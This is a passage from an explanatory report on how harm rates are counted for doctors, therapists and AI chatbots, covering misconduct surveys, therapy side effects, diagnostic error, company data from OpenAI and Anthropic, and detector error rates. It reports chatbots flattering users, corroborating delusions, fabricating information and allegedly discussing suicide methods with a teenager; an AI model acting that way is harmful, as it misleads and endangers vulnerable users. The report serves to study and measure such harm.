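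Pope and Vetter (1991), in *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*, found more cases by asking therapists who treated the victims afterward. They wrote to 1,320 psychologists and got usable answers from 647. Half of these had treated at least one patient who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist, and together they described 958 such patients. The psychologists judged that 90% of these patients had suffered harm, and that another 42 patients had made false allegations. Pope and Vetter could not calculate a base rate because they did not know how many patients the psychologists had seen.

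Pope and Vetter report that only 12% of the 958 patients had filed a formal complaint with a board, a court or another authority. The true share is probably lower because, as they point out, patients who look for a second therapist may be more willing and able to complain than those who never seek help again, and the second therapist may encourage them to do so.

### Fourteen times the official rate

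These surveys let us estimate how much official records miss. Sindhu and colleagues found 10.78 data-bank reports of sexual misconduct per 100,000 US doctors a year, which adds up to about 0.32% over 30 years. The pooled survey figure of 4.4% is about 14 times as high. Taken literally, these figures imply that the records have a detection rate of about 7%. That is plausible given Pope and Vetter's 12% complaint rate, and even a little high, since more than half of the complaints would have to end in an official report. However, a therapist with several victims has several chances of being reported.

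The ratio is only indicative, because the two figures differ in several ways. The surveys cover therapists, while the records cover all doctors, whose average rate is probably lower than psychiatrists'. The surveys are from 1977 to 1994 and the records from 2000 to 2019, so if conduct actually improved in between, the ratio is too high. The records also count reports rather than doctors and include misconduct against employees, which the surveys leave out. The therapists' careers were still under way when they were surveyed, so 30 years of records may be too long a period for comparison.

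Changing these choices one at a time gives very different answers. The last two rows use the range that Clemens and colleagues cite from anonymous surveys of physicians, so the data at least come from the right profession.

| Survey figure | Total from records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% of US therapists, against 30 years of records | 0.32% | 14 |
| 4.4% of US therapists, against 15 years of records | 0.16% | 27 |
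| 3% of therapists in the newer survey, including former clients | 0.32% | 9 |
| Under 1% of therapists in the newer survey, during therapy | 0.32% | At most 3 |
| 3.3% of physicians, the lowest survey | 0.32% | 10 |
| 14.5% of physicians, the highest survey | 0.32% | 45 |

All six ratios could be above one, and most are far above it. This is enough to conclude that official records miss most sexual misconduct by doctors and therapists, but not enough to estimate the true rate by multiplying a discipline rate by 14.

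DuBois, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Egregious Ethical Violations in Medical Practice*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider group of offences: sexual abuse, criminal prescribing of opioids, and unnecessary surgery for profit. They cite figures showing that about five in 1,000 doctors are disciplined each year and 1.1 in 1,000 are disciplined severely. They argue that most egregious violations never reach a board, and some boards seldom act on those that do, so the violations must be "far more prevalent" than the databases indicate.

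Their main example is Larry Nassar, a sports doctor who molested more than 265 girls and young women over more than 20 years. At least eight times, victims told someone in authority who did not inform the medical board. When the police first heard of the abuse, he persuaded them that he had been giving normal treatment. His case shows how a doctor with hundreds of victims can go decades without a disciplinary record.

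The argument is convincing about the direction of the error but gives no estimate of its size. The research behind it also has a selection problem. In *Serious Ethical Violations in Medicine* (2019), DuBois, Anderson and colleagues analysed 280 known cases and found that 97% involved repeated wrongdoing. But repeat offenders are much easier to catch. If each victim has a 5% chance of bringing an offender to light, an offender with 20 victims has a 64% chance of exposure. The share of repeat offenders is therefore probably lower among all offenders than among those caught.

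### Lasting harm from psychotherapy

Sexual abuse is rare compared with ordinary bad outcomes. Crawford, Thana and colleagues (2016), in *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment*, surveyed people treated by 184 services in England and Wales. Of the 14,587 who replied, 763 (5.2%) said they had experienced lasting bad effects from the treatment. "Lasting" excludes the short-lived upset that therapy often causes, which patients had distinguished from lasting harm in interviews.

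McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues (2021), in *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions*, asked patients of English specialist services a similar question. They found that 14.1% reported lasting negative effects and another 13.7% gave a neutral answer. The explanation they favour for the higher figure is that these services treat more severe and complex cases. Unlike in the earlier survey, all of the patients had also finished or dropped out of treatment.

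Only 14.8% of the 4,462 people contacted replied. If none of the people who didn't reply had lasting bad effects, the rate among everyone contacted would be 2%. But the low response may have hidden some harm, because people over 65 were overrepresented and were the least likely to report bad effects. They made up 31% of the respondents but 18% of the patients in the services' records. 16% of them gave a neutral or negative answer, compared with 25% to 37% in the younger groups.

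Broader questions produce much higher rates. Strauss and colleagues gave 244 German therapy patients a list of 20 possible negative effects, and 56.6% reported at least one that they attributed to the treatment. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* reports a rate of 24% among its own participants and cites 31.1% in a Chinese online survey and about 41% among young patients. The range from 5.2% to 56.6% reflects differences in the questionnaires more than differences in the quality of therapy.

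Patients can also find the same therapy both helpful and harmful. *Therapists as Patients*, an older survey of American psychologists about their own therapy, found that only two respondents called it unhelpful, yet 22% said it had been harmful in some way. The number of people with any negative effect therefore can't be treated as the number whom therapy left worse off.

Researchers who study side effects separate harm from failure. In Steenstra's summary of their scheme in *AI Psychotherapy*, an unwanted event is anything burdensome that happens during treatment, whatever the cause. It is a side effect if correct treatment caused it and a malpractice reaction if incorrect treatment did. *Mostly harmless?*, a paper on clinical guidelines, likewise reserves "adverse effects" for the consequences of correctly applied therapy. A patient who faces a feared situation during phobia treatment will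 be distressed even if the therapist does everything right.

Some answers Strauss and colleagues collected come closer to failure by the therapist. Of their 244 patients, 16.8% felt violated by something the therapist had said, 6.5% felt forced to do things they did not want to do, and 5.7% felt mocked. One patient reported a breach of confidentiality, compared with 10% of the psychologists in *Therapists as Patients*. Psychologists know the rules on confidentiality, so they may notice breaches that other patients miss, and they may also apply a stricter definition.

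Researchers can also measure how many patients get worse during treatment. In the German survey, 13.1% of respondents said their physical well-being had deteriorated, 13.1% said their ability to work had deteriorated, and 67.7% said their depressed mood had improved. But some people with depression get worse with or without treatment. In a 2018 meta-analysis, *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression*, Cuijpers and colleagues therefore compared treated patients with control groups. The median deterioration rate was 4% with therapy and 11% without it. So therapy can prevent more deterioration than it causes even when 4% of patients get worse. Few trials had reported deterioration rates, though, and those that did may not be typical.

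### Harm to hospital patients

Hospital researchers mostly rely on record reviews, also called chart reviews. Nurses or other trained staff search a random sample of patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then decide whether the care caused it and whether it was preventable. A well-known estimate comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, whose office reviewed the records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In 2010 the office estimated that 13.5% of such patients had an adverse event, meaning serious harm such as a longer stay, permanent injury or death, and that another 13.5% had only temporary harm. The reviewing doctors judged 44% of all these events preventable.

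The office repeated the exercise for October 2018 and found little change. Adverse events affected 12% of patients and temporary harm affected 13%, and 43% of the events were preventable. Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, including younger adults, and found at least one adverse event in 23.6%. They also counted milder harm, so their higher figure is not evidence that Massachusetts hospitals were twice as dangerous as the national average. The inspector general's two categories for the same year add up to 25%.

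Most of these events were not failures. For example, a patient may have an allergic reaction to a correctly chosen drug that nobody knew to avoid. Bates and colleagues judged that 6.8% of admissions involved a preventable event, and 1.0% involved a preventable event that was serious or worse. Someone could therefore quote 23.6% or 1.0% from the same records, depending on whether they wanted hospitals to look bad or good.

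Record reviews also show that ordinary reporting channels miss most harm. In 2012 the inspector general's office found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the harmful events it identified in 2008 to their hospitals' own incident-reporting systems. Reporting was this low even though these systems are internal and usually confidential, so using them takes much less courage than complaining to a board.

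Record reviewers can't find a symptom or conversation that nobody wrote down, which makes bad advice harder to detect than a fall or an infection. Reviewers also often disagree about whether harm was preventable, and knowing that a patient died can make an earlier decision look worse than it did at the time.

### The dispute over diagnostic error

A wrong or late diagnosis is the medical failure that most resembles a chatbot's bad answer. Estimates of how often diagnoses are wrong or late vary widely, and people disagree about how much to trust them.

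The usual estimate for ordinary outpatient care comes from Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*. They combined three studies of medical records and counted a case as an error if the record showed a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis sooner. They estimated that such errors affect about 5% of US adults a year, or 12 million people, and that about half of the errors could have caused harm. The figure is an extrapolation, but the definition of error is fair to doctors because it excludes diseases that nobody could have recognised from the information available.

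The most disputed estimates are for emergency departments. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a misdiagnosis and that about 250,000 Americans a year die as a result. The American College of Emergency Physicians and other medical organisations objected. The death estimate depended on a Canadian study of 503 patients, one of whom had died after a misdiagnosis. Applying that rate, about 0.2%, to the 130 million US emergency visits each year gives about 260,000 deaths.

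The critics were right about the death estimate. It rests on a single death, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or roughly 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. That weakness is not a reason to dismiss the 5.7% misdiagnosis rate, which had more studies behind it.

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimates that diagnostic errors cause 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year across all kinds of care. It multiplies the number of people who develop dangerous diseases such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer by published rates of error and serious harm for each disease. This estimate doesn't depend on one death, but it assumes that error rates from selected studies apply nationwide and that better diagnosis would have changed the outcome.

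The choice of patients matters at least as much as the method. Auerbach and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care*, found errors in 23% of the cases they reviewed. These were the hospital patients with the worst outcomes, so the figure is equivalent to an AI's failure rate on a test of hard cases.

### Which of these rates suit an AI that gives advice

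The total for hospital harm is a poor baseline for a medical chatbot, because an AI that only talks can't infect a wound or operate on the wrong knee. In the Massachusetts study, more than half of the adverse events came from surgery and other procedures, infections, and nursing problems such as falls. A chatbot would easily do less harm than the total even if its advice were poor. The surveys of sexual misconduct are unsuitable for the same reason. Drug events, at 39% of the total, are more relevant, but only where someone chose the wrong drug or dose.

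Outpatient diagnostic error is the best match for a chatbot that people consult about symptoms. For a fair comparison, reviewers would have to ask whether the doctor or the AI could have reached the right diagnosis from the information it had or should have asked for, and apply that test equally to both. They would also have to convert the 5%, a yearly rate per adult, into a rate per visit before comparing it with a chatbot's rate per conversation, because an adult may see a doctor several times a year.

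For therapy chatbots, the English surveys offer a simpler comparison. A company or an outside researcher could ask a random sample of users the surveys' question about lasting bad effects, word for word. The 5.2% from the larger survey would be a reasonable first baseline for a service whose users have mild or moderate problems, and the 14.1% for one with severely ill users. The sample would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, since those it harmed may be the first to leave.

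Even then, the answers would show how many people blame the chatbot for harm, not how much harm it caused. Someone who gets worse may be less likely to blame an app they use occasionally than a therapist they see every week. A control group solves this problem for both chatbots and therapists, because it shows how many people would have got worse anyway.

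## How harm from deployed AI is counted

Chatbots have no licensing board, so they have no disciplinary record to compare with a doctor's. Most public evidence of the harm they do comes from individual cases that doctors, families and journalists have reported. These cases can show that a failure happened, but they can't give a failure rate because they don't show how many conversations could have led to one. AI companies have that data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates based on users' real conversations with their systems. Those rates mostly measure users' distress or the potential for harm, which are easier to detect in a transcript than harm itself.

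### Case reports and lawsuits

Doctors publish case reports on single patients, usually because something about the case is new. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a typical report involving AI, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors in the patient's psychosis, not the primary cause. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, collected 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time that someone was using generative AI. Because the collection includes only reported cases, it can't show how many have occurred. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, adds that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen delusions but can't establish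 that it does.

By August 2026 OpenAI faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes an August 2025 suit by the family of a 16-year-old who killed himself after using ChatGPT for several hours a day. The family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards that would have kept the chatbot from discussing suicide methods with him. OpenAI responded that it had added protections for users in distress.

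A legal complaint is one side's account. The chat logs attached to it may be good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. The number of suits also depends on whether families find the logs and a lawyer willing to take the case. For human professionals, the equivalent of such a suit is a malpractice claim.

Deaths among users should also be compared with a base rate. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users (as of late 2025) would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would presumably have discussed suicide with ChatGPT first. A list of users who died therefore can't show that chatbots raise the risk, although a transcript can show that a chatbot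 handled a particular user badly.

Low counts are just as hard to interpret. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* also mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. Few people would think to report a relative's delusions to a consumer-protection agency, so these complaints must capture only a tiny share of cases.

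### How an incident database makes an entry

Incident databases collect such cases, which makes them easy to count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that groups news articles about an event into one entry. Software summarises the event and classifies it as an "incident", in which AI has led to harm, or a "hazard", in which it plausibly could. It also generates an explanation for the classification and tags the type of harm and the people affected.

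An OECD entry from August 2026 covers attempts to regulate AI therapy in California. Its headline is *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Therapy Cause Harm to Patients in California*, and its summary repeats that chatbots "have caused harm". But the software classified the event as a hazard, with the explanation that there is "no direct evidence of harm occurring". The entry is still tagged "Psychological" under types of harm.

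A second entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), shows the opposite error. It concerns a Danish study of psychiatric records. The software filed it as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", although the researchers had emphasised that their study does not document a direct causal relationship.

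A count based on headlines or summaries would include both entries. A count based on the monitor's own classification would include one, and a count that required proof that a chatbot caused the harm would include neither. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views. The database is useful for learning what kinds of failure people have alleged and for finding the original reports, but its totals are a poor numerator for a failure rate because they depend on press coverage and on how the software reads it.

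### Psychiatric records

Health records are more promising because the total number of patients treated is known. The Danish researchers, whose work Aarhus University's *New research* summarises, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed the mental health of 38 patients, most often by feeding delusions (11 patients). Another 32 had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for instance to ease loneliness.

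The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but the researchers warn that this is not an incidence rate. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Claude by name. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The count may also be too high in one respect, because some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. People with paranoia often build their delusions around whatever technology they use.

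The denominator is also too broad for judging the risk of using a chatbot, because it includes patients who never used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for mental health, but notes that there are hardly any estimates for patients. The 38 cases would be 0.28% of users if 25% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, and 0.14% if 50% had.

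An American study adds useful detail on what a keyword search picks up. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and three raters sorted them into groups:

- 28 had what the researchers call AI psychosis
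- 17 had neutral interactions with AI
- 28 had delusions about AI, but no documented use of a chatbot

Of the patients in the search, 38% had delusions about AI without any sign that they had talked to one. Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, and in 18 the AI had mainly amplified existing ideas. The researchers conclude that AI psychosis is infrequent but real. Calculating a rate from the 28 cases would require the number of psychosis patients the centre treated in those years, and ideally the number who used chatbots.

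They also point out that most of the cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users. This is weak evidence against the model, because more than half of the study period came after the release and far more people were using chatbots by then.

Two studies may provide better data. South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, has registered a study of how often patients' records mention chatbots and whether chatbot use appears linked to psychotic symptoms. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, psychiatrists in San Francisco plan to work with Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories. Dated logs could help show whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first.

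### Surveys of users and their friends

Surveys produce much higher figures because they count much milder experiences. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux report on 846 Americans aged 18 to 25 who had used generative AI. A screening questionnaire put 241 of them at elevated risk of psychosis. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of this group agreed with each statement describing a delusion-like experience with AI, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the others.

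Some of the statements are worrying. For example, 17.0% of users at elevated risk of psychosis and 3.1% of the rest agreed that "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me". Together they make up 7.1% of all users in the survey, about 100 times the Danish figure of 0.07%. But the statement with the most support in both groups, that AI systems are an attempt by powerful people to control the world, is a political opinion that plenty of healthy people hold. Buck and Maheux recruited their sample through a website that pays people to take surveys, and they say their data do not show that the interactions cause either harm or benefit. People at risk of psychosis may simply bring their existing fears to a chatbot, as they might to a friend.

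Asking people about their acquaintances pushes the figure up further. In Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 13.7% of respondents reported seeing reality-distorting effects from AI in a close friend or partner. Nearly 60% knew someone, counting colleagues and online contacts, who had shared or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot. The 60% sounds like an epidemic, but it needn't mean that many people are affected. If 1% of people had such an experience and each respondent knew 90 people well enough to hear about it, then

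1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 60%

of respondents would know at least one, assuming that cases are spread at random. The same few people appear in many respondents' answers.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI can avoid most of these sampling problems because it holds the conversations. It did not always look at them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts a time when the company was not yet searching them for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In October 2025 it published estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

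| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Not given |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent | Not given | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites the figure of 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. Multiplying the two gives 560,000 people a week. The same calculation for explicit signs of suicidal planning, at 0.15%, gives 1.2 million.

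These are counts of distressed people who use ChatGPT, whether or not it harmed them. A user whom the chatbot talked into a delusion and a user who came to it for help with a long-standing illness are each counted once. Similarly, the number of suicidal patients in an emergency department does not show how many people the hospital has harmed.

Population rates help show whether the figures are surprisingly high. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 5% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. OpenAI's 0.15% isn't directly comparable because it covers one week. The yearly figure could range from 0.15%, if the same users showed explicit signs every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if different users did each week. The survey's 1.4% is well within that range, so the comparison doesn't show that suicidal planning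 is unusually common or rare among ChatGPT users.

The figure for psychosis is also unsurprising. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about 1 in 300 people, nearly five times OpenAI's 0.07%. Most people with schizophrenia are not having an acute episode in any given week, and those who are may not reveal it to a chatbot. The population rates can't rule out that ChatGPT makes some users worse, because even if it had caused a tenth of the cases behind the 0.07%, nobody could tell from the total.

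Reporters covering OpenAI's first report on teenage users, in October 2026, cited figures on time spent rather than distress. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and under 2% used it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average gives little information about the heaviest users, who are probably most at risk.

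The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* raised doubts about how well OpenAI detects distress. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after linking, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered an alert. Both sides could be right. Tests on new accounts do not measure the detection rate for established ones, but a teenager in crisis may well have a new account.

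### The same post's hard-case scores

OpenAI's October 2025 post also contains much more alarming percentages, which come from a test of hard cases. Before releasing an update to GPT-5, OpenAI tested the previous and updated versions on more than 1,000 mental health conversations selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. The previous version complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 27% of them, and the updated version in 92%. OpenAI states that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

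Multiplying the old version's 73% failure rate by 560,000 users could greatly overstate how many people with psychosis or mania ChatGPT mishandled each week. The result would be about 409,000, but most users with possible signs of psychosis don't write messages like those in the test.

The post gives three measures of how much the update helped, and they disagree:

| Topic | Compliance on the hard-case test | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in production traffic | Fall in undesired responses, according to clinicians |
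|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

Different baselines explain part of this. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the baseline in the other columns is the previous GPT-5. The graders also differ, because software scored the hard-case test. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so human judgement is not a firm standard either.

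The production column is the most relevant to ordinary users, but it contains only relative changes. A 65% fall could be a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the post does not include the underlying rates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Raicu quotes, warns that AI companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. Reporting an improvement without the underlying rate fits that pattern, although OpenAI also published the embarrassing 27%.

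### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI finds these conversations with automated detectors, and even a very accurate detector can badly miscount something rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is truly unsafe. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of unsafe conversations, and 99.9% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 99.9% of safe ones. In a million conversations:

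- 100 are unsafe, and the detector flags 90 of them
- 999,900 are safe, and it flags about 1,000 of them by mistake

The detector flags about 1,090 conversations, almost 11 times the number that are unsafe, and only 8% of its flags are right. The formula for recorded failures given earlier left false alarms aside. With them included, it becomes

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

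A researcher who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true share of unsafe conversations from the number of flags. The result depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the same 1,090 flags would imply about 660 unsafe conversations rather than 100. To tell these two detectors apart, people would have to read a great many safe conversations, since 10,000 of them would yield only about ten false alarms at 99.9% specificity and five at 99.95%.

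OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote. It accepts some false alarms in order to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The post doesn't give the detectors' error rates, but its results limit how high the false alarm rate can be. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so unless OpenAI corrected its figures, a detector that flags 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania must have a specificity of at least about 99.99% per message. That is much better than the detector in the example, but most of the flags could still be wrong.

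This error affects weekly user figures more, because one false alarm is enough to count a user. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% per conversation, a healthy user who had ten conversations a week would have a 1% chance of being flagged, many times the 0.07% that OpenAI reported.

Insel's *Chatbot Safety* describes an audit of the therapy chatbot Ash in which an AI screener flagged 800 conversations. The product's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 of the other 344 (23%), so most of those flags were false alarms. The screener was probably right more often about the 456, because a second system had also flagged them.

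People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but this takes staff. The OpenAI team that reviews disturbing messages is tiny and cannot keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes AI judges that look for failures across millions of conversations and sometimes find ones that users did not appear to notice. These judges should raise the detection rate, but without a human check the number of false alarms remains unknown.

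Records on human professionals usually have the opposite fault, with few false alarms and many missed cases. Suppose professionals also had 100 failures in a million visits, and their records caught 7% of them, the rough detection rate estimated above for sexual misconduct. The records would show 7 failures and the AI's detector would show 1,090, so the AI would appear to fail about 156 times as often even though the two services were equally safe.

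### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how a chatbot might harm its users' judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this is also a company's study of its own product. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

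A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore mainly measured *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential in its summary of the study:

| Severe potential for | Rate | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information |
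| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life |

Only the first row describes a failure by the AI. The other two depend on what the user does, and a user could hand over decisions to an AI that gave excellent advice. Adding the rows together would not give a failure rate for Claude, and it would count some conversations twice.

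A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. When a rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

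Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate ratings for reality distortion were about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model had rated just a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, these would make up more than half of the "severe" group. The first filter, by contrast, lowers the count, because it kept only about 90% of the conversations that mattered.

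About 0.49% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly one in ten of these contained a sign that it had happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. They consider their estimates a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. However, the count may also include users who wrote something like "you've opened my eyes" because they had learned something true.

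The overall rate also depends on what people talk about. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. If Anthropic gained a million programmers as customers, its overall rate would fall even if Claude treated no one better. Therapists don't have a similar share of conversations about software, so a comparison with them should use only the personal conversations.

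There is no comparable figure for people, because no researcher has applied Sharma and colleagues' ratings to a large random sample of conversations with doctors, therapists or friends, most of which leave no transcript. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their own health. By their definition, this creates disempowerment potential even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest, so ordinary medical practice would score above zero. A friend who declares someone's partner a narcissist would also score above zero. A small study could start by running the same classifier on therapy sessions that patients had agreed to have recorded.

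Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, has the same problem finding a human figure to compare with Ash's. He concedes that no like-for-like comparison exists, and notes that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder. That figure is a share of deaths, whereas a failure rate for clinicians would require the share of treated patients who die by suicide and the share of those deaths that better care would have prevented.

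### Messages, conversations, users and years

A company can report the same failures per message, per conversation, per user or per year. Suppose, for example, that 1 message in 10,000 receives a harmful response, each conversation has 10 messages and each user has 5 conversations a week. The share of users harmed depends on whether the failures fall on users at random or all on the same few people, who receive only harmful responses.

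| Unit | Failures spread at random | Failures always on the same users |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Conversation | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| User in a week | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| User in a year | 23% | 0.01% |

A critic could truthfully report that 23% of users receive a harmful response each year, while the company truthfully reports a rate of 0.01%. Real failures probably lie between these extremes, because vulnerable users run into trouble more often than others. If a company published its rates for several units, readers could see how concentrated the failures are, but they could not tell from these rates whether the failures came from scattered mistakes or from a single fault that reached all users at once.

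Journalists sometimes confuse the share of messages with the share of conversations. DIGIT reported that 0.05% of conversations with ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thinking, but OpenAI had given that figure for messages. If each conversation had ten messages, the share of conversations could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%.

Multiplying any rate of harm by total use makes it sound larger. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. This count is useful for deciding how much effort to put into prevention, but it isn't enough on its own to compare AI with human professionals.

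Small units can also miss harm that builds gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that harm such as lost sleep or withdrawal from other people can occur even when no message is overtly unsafe. OpenAI acknowledges in a later post on sensitive conversations that signs of risk can be spread across messages. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so a user who drifted over 40 conversations might appear in their data as 40 mild cases.

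For human psychotherapists, the natural unit for counting harm is a patient's whole course of treatment, which often lasts months. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is one user followed over the same period, with deaths, hospital admissions and lasting bad effects counted the same way for both. Converting OpenAI's weekly figures or Anthropic's rates per conversation into that unit requires knowing how often the same users reappear in the data.

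## Tests that put AI and clinicians through the same cases

Unlike records and company data, a test lets graders see every answer, so failures count even if nobody reports them. It also lets AI systems and clinicians work on identical cases. But the test's builders choose the cases and decide what counts as a failure, and either choice can favour one side. The failure rate also applies only to the test's mix of cases, which is usually much harder than ordinary work.

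### How NOHARM measures potential harm

NOHARM, the medical test by Wu and colleagues, takes its cases from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and gets written advice. The researchers chose 100 cases from 4,356 such exchanges in 2023 and 2024, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details that might identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten variants of each case that changed some detail, such as a past illness, without changing the right advice. The cases and their variants make 1,100 tasks.

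To build a marking scheme, the researchers had eight language models suggest good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, and three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 meant that taking it could, and the middle of the scale indicated uncertainty. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

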